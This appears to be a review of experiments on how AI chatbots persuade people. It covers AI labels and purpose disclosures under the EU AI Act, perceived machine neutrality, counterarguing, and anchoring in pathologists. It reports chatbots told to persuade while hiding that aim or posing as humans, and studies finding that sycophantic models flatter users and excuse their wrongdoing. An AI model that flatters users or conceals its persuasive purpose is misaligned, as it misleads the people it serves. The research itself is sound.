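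The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot wrote somewhat less as Nicole, and because a teacher in a border city might seem to know such students firsthand. It also shows the effect of belief only if participants believed Nicole was real, and people who take online studies for pay may well have guessed that she wasn't. Models have since become more persuasive. In the 2025 paper, chatbots did about as well as campaign advertisements, but in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven newer models did better than the advertisements.

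One experiment did find that people respond more to a chatbot when they think it is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had a chatbot argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each believed. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To keep up the deception, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

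Participants who knew they were talking to an AI lowered their confidence in the theory by 7 points out of 100, compared with about 13 for those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants found the supposed human less threatening and more neutral. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the conversation would be more persuasive when people knew they were talking to an AI, because they would feel less judged by a machine.

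However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those who finished that arm of the study. No one in the AI arm could be excluded for this reason. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade in general, in which case the exclusion removed such people from only one arm. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would shrink the gap between the arms from about 6 points to less than 2, which a study of this size could not distinguish from chance. Ballot and colleagues found the excluded people similar in age, education and initial belief, but resistance to persuasion matters more here.

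If the gap is real, the topic may explain why Boissin and colleagues did not find it. People may pay more attention to who is speaking when the subject is their health. They may also have become warier of chatbots between the two experiments. An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023), summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 people. It found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally, though AI had less effect on people's stated intentions.

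### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

In all of these experiments, the label indicated who or what was speaking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared that kind of notice with one that also stated the chatbot's purpose. The 1,500 UK adults recruited in late July 2026 each rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. They chose policies on which an earlier experiment had produced large shifts, so that there would be a persuasive effect for a notice to reduce.

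The control group of 509 people saw no notice. A second group of 494 had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The remaining 497 people saw the same card, but also read on it that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had been instructed not to admit this during the conversation. Below that, they could read the chatbot's exact instructions. Their banner also mentioned the aim of changing their opinion. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which notice each person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

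Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, by 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and by 6.3 points in the group that also learned the purpose.

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test on the AI label. Before collecting data, they set 3.7 points as the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They rejected both the hypothesis that the label lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the hypothesis that it raised persuasion by at least that much. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, they estimated a difference of 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The 3.7-point margin is large compared with the whole shift of 12.6 points, but the interval is well within that margin, so the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the persuasion.

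Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the difference between the two notices using the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn from experience how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they use what they know about motives and tactics to cope with it, for example by doubting the claims or arguing back. On this theory, a notice helps if it reveals a motive people had not recognised, and adds little if the motive is already obvious. The label "AI-generated" gives a source but no motive, so it shouldn't trigger this response.

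The other measures were mostly consistent with this result. The AI label did not make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, but the statement of purpose raised this awareness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. People who read the statement also reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws and thinking of objections as they read). They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. In the chats, 15.5% of this group used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group and 7.5% of the group that saw only the label.

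This does not prove that counterarguing caused the smaller shift. Participants answered the questions about it after rating the policy, so people whose opinions had not changed may have remembered being more critical than they were. The phrases in the chats are better evidence, because people typed them before the final rating. However, those who knew the purpose also wrote slightly more messages, which gave them more chances to disagree. Some people may also have underreported how much their opinions changed, because they had just read that a chatbot would try to change them and did not want to admit that it had.

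It's also unclear which part of the longer notice made the difference. Everyone in the experiment had some idea of the chatbot's purpose, because they learned from the survey that a campaign was behind the chat. The longer notice added a blunt statement of the chatbot's goal, its method, and that it had been told to hide its goal. That instruction to hide the goal could make people distrust the chatbot even if they already knew what the goal was.

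An earlier experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, varied the features of chats in which GPT-4 argued against people's conspiracy theories. The chats remained effective when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds. They stopped working only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. So a stated aim to persuade does not always weaken a chatbot, and an order to conceal that aim may matter more. But the experiment divided 1,297 people among eight versions of the chat, so it could have missed a moderate reduction in persuasion. Facts about a conspiracy theory may also leave less room for doubt than facts about a disputed policy. An experiment that disclosed the aim to some people and both the aim and the concealment to others would help settle this.

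### What people already knew

At the end of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of the control group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, although nobody had told them. In the other two groups, 99% said so. Nearly a third of the control group remembered an AI label they had never seen. The label therefore changed almost no one's belief about whether they were talking to an AI.

The experiment shows that a label is redundant when people have already worked out that they are talking to an AI. It doesn't show whether that knowledge protected them, because hardly anyone in the experiment lacked it. If people had taken the chatbot for a human campaigner, it might have shifted their views by, say, 20 points, in which case knowing that it was an AI protected all three groups equally.

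Experiments in which some people thought they were dealing with a human are stronger evidence here, because they change the belief itself. Gallegos and colleagues changed it most successfully and found no clear effect on persuasion. Neither did Boissin and colleagues, who changed it only in part, or Chen, Kalla and colleagues. The belief did seem to matter in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, but the chatbot that people knew was an AI still had more than half the effect of the supposed human. Knowing that the source is an AI may therefore protect people somewhat on some topics, but people who know it remain easy to persuade.

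These experiments also bear on whether people are more easily persuaded when they believe the source has a mind. Someone who thinks she is arguing with a journalist believes the arguments come from a person who means them. If that belief made arguments much more convincing, the supposed humans should have been much more persuasive than the admitted AIs, and mostly they were not. Ballot and colleagues also asked the people who knew they were talking to an AI how far they thought it had intended its replies and could have chosen to respond differently. Those who saw more agency in it did not change their beliefs any more than the rest. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT were no more willing to follow its advice.

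But nearly all the messages in these experiments relied on facts and reasons. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may weaken such messages unusually little, and that a label could make an AI less persuasive if it used personal or emotional appeals instead.

### Should a good argument lose force when its source is known?

An argument is as good from a chatbot as from a professor if the reader can check every step. Suppose she reads a message with calculations to support the claim that a bus scheme would pay for itself. Once she has checked the calculations, learning that a language model produced them gives her no reason to change her mind. Rejecting them because of their source would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. On this view, people in the labelling experiments who ignored the label may have been reasoning well.

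But most persuasive messages also depend on trust. Few people will look up the studies and statistics that a chatbot cites in a short chat, so they have to rely on the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an automated fact-check rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate with these instructions and 78% with others. People who knew this would have good reason to discount what the chatbot said, but they can't learn it from the label "AI-generated". Whether the label should lower their trust at all depends on who they would otherwise have thought wrote the message, since an AI may well be more reliable than an anonymous stranger on social media.

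It is clearer why an AI label should make personal stories much less persuasive. If Nicole says she has watched bright students give up on college, readers can treat her experience as evidence until they learn that she doesn't exist. Experiments that used statistics and expert opinion may therefore have tested labels where they were least likely to work.

Knowing an argument's purpose gives people a better reason to discount it. A chatbot told to defend one side gives a biased sample of the facts, even if all of them are true. The people who moved by 6 points instead of 13 may have been correcting for this. We can't tell whether they corrected by the right amount without knowing how good the arguments were. Ideally, they would have discounted weak arguments more than strong ones. The estimated effect of the notice was negative on all 60 policies, but the statistical method pulls estimates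 for single policies towards the average, so the effects may look more uniform than they are.

Greater suspicion also has a downside when the chatbot is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued against economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Warning participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the change in belief by 28%. If the economists are right, the warning led participants to keep more of a mistaken belief.

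### Article 50 and the case for labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. It requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. It does not prescribe a particular design, and it makes an exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it was to almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

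The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that Article 50 will make openly artificial chatbots less persuasive. It offers much less evidence about cases in which people wouldn't otherwise know they were dealing with an AI, such as a chatbot that calls itself Nicole. If Ballot and colleagues are right, operators could benefit from such a disguise, at least on health. Social media posts are another case, since people often can't tell who or what wrote them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results do not apply to labels in feeds.

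The best evidence that labels can reduce influence comes from experiments with images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels also made people somewhat less likely to say they would share the posts. This makes sense because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, whereas an argument for a flood barrier may be just as strong after readers learn that software wrote it.

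A label may also help people decide whether to talk to a chatbot at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this, because they required at least two rounds of chat. In another study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (March 2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Both groups found outreach by an AI less acceptable than outreach by a human, saw it as a greater threat to their autonomy, and were more inclined to avoid future contact from the campaign. They were reacting to descriptions, and avoiding a real chatbot takes more effort than saying in a survey that you would. Still, the label is useful to someone who would rather not discuss politics with a machine, even if it wouldn't change how she responds to the arguments. She may also object to being deceived about whom she is talking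 to.

For persuasion itself, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look to another EU law, the 2024 regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label, name their sponsor, and explain any targeting based on personal data. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require operators to state what a chatbot has been instructed to achieve, in addition to labeling it as AI.

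Participants who learned the chatbot's purpose from the notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest operator, such as a health agency using a chatbot to encourage vaccination, might meet the same reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice in a single conversation, and they acknowledge that people may stop noticing such statements after seeing them many times. A bigger problem is that the operator decides what to report. In the experiment, participants read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. A campaign that writes its own notice has a strong incentive to omit that order, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

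## Does seeing the machine as neutral make people easier to persuade?

The people who read Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer notice knew which side the chatbot was arguing for, and they argued back. Most chatbots come without such a notice, so users have to guess a chatbot's purpose. A natural guess is that it is neutral, since a program doesn't vote or gain anything by winning an argument. A user who reasons this way is right that the program has no mind, but she may become less wary as a result, and the people who wrote its instructions may well have a political or other interest in persuading her.

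### The machine heuristic

People often judge a machine's output by what they believe about machines in general. Communication researchers call this shortcut the machine heuristic, a term that goes back to work by S. Shyam Sundar in the 2000s. Someone who thinks machines are exact and impartial will assume a particular answer is too, without checking it. Boissin and colleagues mention the related idea that a language model gives partisans few of the cues that usually make them suspicious, because it appears to be neither Democrat nor Republican, neither urban nor rural. Ballot and colleagues cite several experiments consistent with this. For example, Republican partisans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were credited to an AI rather than a human.

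The same shortcut can count against machines. People who think of machines as cold and literal will expect poor advice on a family quarrel. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which reports two German surveys, summarises research in which people preferred a human for subjective tasks and moral decisions because they thought machines lack a mind and emotions. People also considered AI less competent to advise on society's problems. A machine's reputation for objectivity may also depend on how it writes. The same paper describes an experiment by Tandoc, Yao and Wu in which readers found an AI author and its article less credible when the writing did not seem objective. A chatbot that argues for one side may therefore lose some of the trust it would get for reporting facts.

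The heuristic can explain almost any result after the fact. If an AI label makes a message more persuasive, researchers can say that people saw the machine as objective, and if the label makes it less persuasive, that they saw it as cold. Lin and Zhang needed both explanations for a single experiment. Researchers can test the heuristic only if they also measure what participants thought of the machine. Ballot and colleagues add that the heuristic comes from research on systems such as news recommenders, and that people may think differently about a machine they can converse with.

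### Openness to the other side

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, tested the favourable half of the heuristic in four preregistered studies with 2,061 people. Participants read an argument against their own position on a divisive issue. Everyone in a given study read the same text, prepared by the researchers, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a person or group.

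A conference version, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's *Receptive to AI* (2025), has a slightly larger total sample and gives the results study by study. In the first study, on universal healthcare, readers rated ChatGPT as less biased than another study participant (4.14 against 4.64), more informative (6.16 against 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59). In the second, the human source was a healthcare expert, and readers again rated ChatGPT as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. The third compared Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with a social media influencer on vaccination, and the fourth compared PaLM 2, another Google model, with an advocacy group on gun control. In both, people said they were more receptive to the argument, and more willing to share it, when it came from the AI. In the fourth, they also felt somewhat warmer towards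 people on the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

The advantage depends partly on who the human is. ChatGPT's ratings hardly changed between the first two studies, but the expert in the second seemed more biased and much more intent on persuading (6.54) than the fellow participant in the first. Most readers also expect influencers and advocacy groups to push a view. None of the studies used a human with a reputation for impartiality, such as a judge or a reference librarian. They therefore show only that an AI looks neutral compared with people who have taken a side.

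Someone can also be open to an opposing argument, and even send it to a friend, without being persuaded by it. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Gallegos and colleagues, who measured support for policies directly, found no significant advantage for an AI label over a human one, although they chose little-discussed policies on which readers may have had less hostility for a neutral source to overcome. Openness isn't harmful in itself. Many people would like partisans to listen to each other more, and Lu hopes that AI sources could help a little. But in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala points out that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate". If people listen more readily to an AI, they will also do so when it is wrong.

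People also have to choose to read a message before it can persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch observe that most research on AI persuasion measures the attitudes of participants who had no choice about what they saw. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) instead asked 2,011 Americans to evaluate news stories whose sources and other features varied at random. If people saw AI as neutral, they should have favoured its stories over those from the opposing political side. Zoizner and colleagues found that people trusted AI-attributed news as little as news from the other side and were just as unwilling to read it, while they strongly preferred sources that shared their views. This held on polarising and non-polarising issues and regardless of people's existing attitudes to AI.

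Ballot and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories helps reconcile these findings. Some participants talked with a partner presented as human, such as a student or a journalist, who had no obvious stake in the matter. Participants rated these partners as more neutral than the AI, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found. Those who rated their partner as more neutral tended to show a larger drop in belief. The supposed humans reduced belief by roughly 6 points more than the AI, and in a statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for nearly 4 of those points. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who thought more highly of AI as a discussion partner found the chatbot more neutral and changed their minds more.

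Seeming neutral may therefore help any source persuade, but an AI only sometimes seems neutral. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because participants rated neutrality after the debate. They may have called the chatbot neutral because it had convinced them, or biased because they had just lost an argument to it. The reputation of chatbots may also have changed. Bard became Gemini in early 2024, so at least one of Lu and colleagues' studies probably took place before then. Ballot and colleagues point to disappointing experiences and bad press in the meantime.

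### Arguing less with something that cannot change its mind

Believing that nobody is there can make people easier for a chatbot to persuade, even if the chatbot does not seem neutral. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to move each person towards the opposite of their starting position.

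People argued less with the supposed AI. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino and Jung link the two results by explaining that arguing makes people think of reasons for their own position. Someone who prefers to exercise in the evening might reply that it relieves stress, and each further rebuttal makes her think of another reason. If she only listens, she hears reasons to exercise in the morning without coming up with any for the evening.

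In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. When Tomaino and Jung asked why, many answered that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Three variations on the experiment fit this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank, when the researchers either told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message that they could not answer, whether it came from a human or an AI.

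In these experiments, thinking of the chatbot as something other than a mind made people easier to persuade. Users can often change a chatbot's position within a conversation, but the model usually starts the next one from the same position as before, so they can achieve little lasting change. Users who conclude that arguing is pointless are still mistaken, because on Tomaino and Jung's account, arguing strengthens their own views whether or not the chatbot gives way.

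This explanation differs from Lu and colleagues' because a debater with a hard-coded position is not neutral. People who think of a chatbot this way may not trust it at all, yet still be persuaded because they don't bother to resist. A questionnaire about trust or perceived bias would not reveal this.

Boissin and colleagues used a fairly similar set-up and found no difference in persuasion between an AI and a supposed human expert. In their transcripts, people who knew they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but they did not differ significantly in their use of words that connect the steps of an argument or express certainty and doubt. By that rough measure, they argued as much with the AI as others did with the expert. This would explain the result if Tomaino and Jung are right that people who argue equally are about equally persuaded, but it does not explain why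 the AI label made people argue less in one study and not in the other.

The topic is probably part of the answer. No fact settles when to exercise, so how firmly someone holds her view may depend on how many reasons she has in mind, and arguing gives her more. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked can meet evidence she has never heard of, and repeating her view won't answer it. Boissin and colleagues also asked participants to explain their belief before the chat, so everyone had already gone over some of their reasons, no matter whom they talked to afterwards.

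The length of the conversation may also matter, because Boissin and colleagues allowed only two rounds. But a longer conversation did not give the AI an advantage in a similar experiment by the political scientist Natasha Goel and her colleagues. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel 2025), people talked to GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes about false beliefs, such as that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers described the partner as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The chats made people less certain of these beliefs, and 29% of participants reversed their position. Believing the partner was an expert increased the change, but believing it was ChatGPT did not.

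A third difference between the experiments is that Tomaino and Jung's supposed human was a fellow participant, while Boissin and colleagues' was an expert. People may argue with an equal but defer to an expert, which would hide any tendency to argue less with an AI. But then the ChatGPT label should have done better than the layperson label in Goel's experiment, and she reports no special benefit from it. For now, the difference in topic remains the best explanation. This would be easy to check by giving the same participants one question of taste and one of fact, with a fellow participant as the supposed human in both.

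If susceptibility depends on the topic, people may be most exposed in decisions they regard as minor. Tomaino mentions what to buy, where to travel, what to eat and what to watch. His summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so they could be small. An opinion about morning exercise is also easier to change than most.

### Hearing that the machine has a side

If seeming neutral makes a chatbot more persuasive, it should become less persuasive when people hear that it is not neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in December 2025 and January 2026, in their experiment with 2,144 Americans on beliefs that most economists reject. The six beliefs included the ideas that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, argued against one of them over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive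 but truthful.

A quarter of the participants saw no warning beforehand. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of these also read true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. In this group, Republicans read that Altman had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund.

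Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning thus reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22% after the longer warning. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference.

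Many chatbots carry small print similar to the general warning, and this result suggests that it does little to make people more resistant. The result also complicates the idea that chatbots persuade people by seeming neutral, because those who read the general warning learned that ChatGPT might well be biased and were persuaded as much as before. People resisted more only when the bias ran against their own side. Perhaps a chatbot can persuade people without seeming neutral, as long as it doesn't seem to oppose them.

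The transcripts show that people who saw the longer warning resisted by writing more and arguing more, according to a language model that compared the transcripts in pairs. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that some might dismiss a biased source or put less effort into the conversation. The result agrees with the other experiments on counterarguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants argued more and changed their views less when they knew the chatbot's purpose. In Tomaino and Jung's experiment, people who thought the chatbot's position was fixed argued less and were persuaded more.

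The 28% figure doesn't measure how much of ChatGPT's influence came from its neutral image, because some participants, more often Republicans, already thought it was biased against their party, and others did not believe the warning. But more than two thirds of the effect remained even after the longer warning, so much of it probably has another source. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces AI's lead over skilled human persuaders to the amount of information it can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. If people could tell which partner was the machine, a large advantage from seeming neutral should have kept the AI ahead even then.

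The partisan warnings seem to have made people more resistant to what most economists consider correct, without making them more discerning. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. People apparently discounted the source as a whole, without considering which position its supposed bias would favour. For example, a Republican who favours rent control and hears that ChatGPT leans left has some reason to take it more seriously when it argues against rent control, because the American left tends to support the policy.

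Such warnings would also be easy to misuse. The researchers told participants only true things about Altman, and they found suitable material for both parties. A politician who wanted supporters to ignore a chatbot's corrections could do the same without lying. The warnings also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which undoes the openness that Lu and colleagues hoped to use against polarisation. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one short conversation with one model, so they could not tell how long the suspicion lasts.

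### Flattery that passes for an impartial verdict

The chatbots in all these experiments argued against people's views. Apparent neutrality could do more harm when a chatbot agrees with its user, because the user doesn't resist and the agreement sounds like an impartial judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

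The models seldom told users outright that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The answer sounds like a counsellor weighing the evidence, but it gives the user an excuse for the deception.

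In one of three experiments on the effects of such replies, 801 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had, although the text was the same. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, people whose reply took their side rated themselves about 1.5 points higher than those told they were wrong. They were also about one point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

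The supposed author made no significant difference to either result. When people believed an AI had written the reply, they rated it lower and trusted the AI less, especially its moral integrity, but the flattery affected them just as much. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that the trust associated with seeing a mind in ChatGPT was not reflected in people's choices when it gave them advice on populations.

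One explanation is that the supposed human was a stranger, who has about as little reason to flatter as a machine does. People know that a close friend tends to take their side, so they may give that friend's support less weight. An experiment that attributed the same reply to a friend would better test whether seeming impartial makes a chatbot more persuasive.

Participants did see the flattering replies as impartial, often describing them with words such as "objective" and "fair". People who received critical replies used such words about as often. Stanford University takes this to mean that users could not tell when an AI was agreeing too readily. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes the chatbot instructions from a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified,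 and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so both were partial by design. If people called the two equally objective, they were mistaking slanted verdicts for fair ones, and the problem may go beyond excessive agreement.

In the experiment with 801 people, those who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected by the flattery. This is the most direct sign that apparent neutrality adds to a sycophantic model's influence, but it is only a correlation, since someone who already thought she was in the right would find a reply that agreed with her both convincing and objective. Another of the experiments compared replies that sounded warm and human with plain, machine-like ones, and found no significant difference in how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A neutral tone, at least, does not seem necessary for the influence.

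The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral reply. Some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. A neutral comparison is hard to construct, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference was smaller in the live experiment, at about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. Nobody could determine who was at fault in those conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

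Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like sycophantic models less once the flattery becomes visible. Fogg and Nass's experiment from the 1990s gives some reason to doubt this, since people enjoyed a computer's praise even when they knew it was unrelated to their work. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's perspective, which may partly explain their effect. Supplying that perspective may therefore help more than making the flattery visible. A user could describe the same quarrel from the other side in a new conversation and check whether the replies present that person's conduct as equally understandable.

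## How far does a chatbot's answer pull a person's own judgement?

People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot have usually judged it already, and a flattering reply only makes them more certain. To measure how far a machine's answer can change people's judgement, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. They can ask them before they see the answer, or compare them with similar people who never see one. Most of these experiments use questions with a correct answer, so they can also show whether people were right to change their minds. The participants generally know that the answer comes from a machine.

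### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that a person sees first pulls their later judgement towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In one of their examples, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 for some people and at 65 for others, and both groups then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Nobody could have thought that the wheel knew anything about the United Nations, so knowing that a source has no mind does not prevent anchoring.

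Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Researchers first studied it in aviation. People with this bias may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or do something wrong because the system suggested it.

Suppose a pathologist thinks that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees a program's estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%. This could be anchoring, which could happen even if she thought poorly of the program. Now suppose she correctly judges that a sample has too few tumour cells for a genetic test, but orders the test because the program's estimate is high enough. That is automation bias, and it depends on her trusting the program's estimate over her own. Telling her that the program is often wrong should help against automation bias, but it may do little against anchoring, since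 people anchor even on numbers from a wheel of fortune.

In practice, researchers often cannot separate anchoring on a machine's output from automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat such anchoring as one part of automation bias and use the same measure of reliance for both.

### How much weight advice deserves

The usual measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

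weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first says 40, receives the advice 60 and ends at 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matches her first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. An average weight can mislead, because a group averages 0.5 if half of its members ignore the advice and the other half adopt it, even though nobody moved halfway.

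A weight of 0.5 can be right. Suppose that her estimates and the adviser's are each typically off by 10 points, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. When she averages the two numbers, some of the errors cancel out and the typical error falls to about 7. In general, the best weight for the advice is s² / (s² + a²), where s is her typical error and a is the adviser's. If hers stays at 10, the best weight is 100 / 125, or 0.8, for an adviser whose typical error is 5, and 100 / 500, or 0.2, for one whose typical error is 20.

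Moving towards a machine's answer is not in itself a sign of bias. People usually move too little when other people advise them. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the typical weight given to such advice at about 0.3, where 0.5 would generally be rational. They also cite an experiment in which people gave an algorithm's advice a weight of about 0.45, and another in which general practitioners gave 0.54 to a program that assessed cancer risk. If the algorithms were at least as accurate as the people, those who gave their advice more weight were correcting a common mistake.

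A person biased toward a chatbot would fail to discount its bad advice. But she can discount it only if she has some sign that it is bad, such as her own knowledge, an odd explanation, or a record of past errors. Without such a sign, the best she can do is weigh every answer by how reliable the chatbot is on average, and she will sometimes be badly misled.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

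Rosbach and colleagues tested people who should be able to recognise bad advice. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss mutations if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with the help of a real AI system, which gave its own percentage and marked the cells it had detected. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

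The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a dividing line of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the line as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert crossed the line to agree with the system. This corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and made a correct estimate wrong in the other 38. The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine.

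This 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI. The AI could overturn a correct judgement only when the expert was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate in those cases must have been higher. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some correct estimates would have become wrong on a second look even without AI. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so we can't tell how many.

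The experts gave the AI's number a weight of about 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, larger than the typical 0.3. But the AI's weight doesn't seem excessive, because it is slightly below the 0.5 they describe as rational, and the AI was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 cases and further away in 234.

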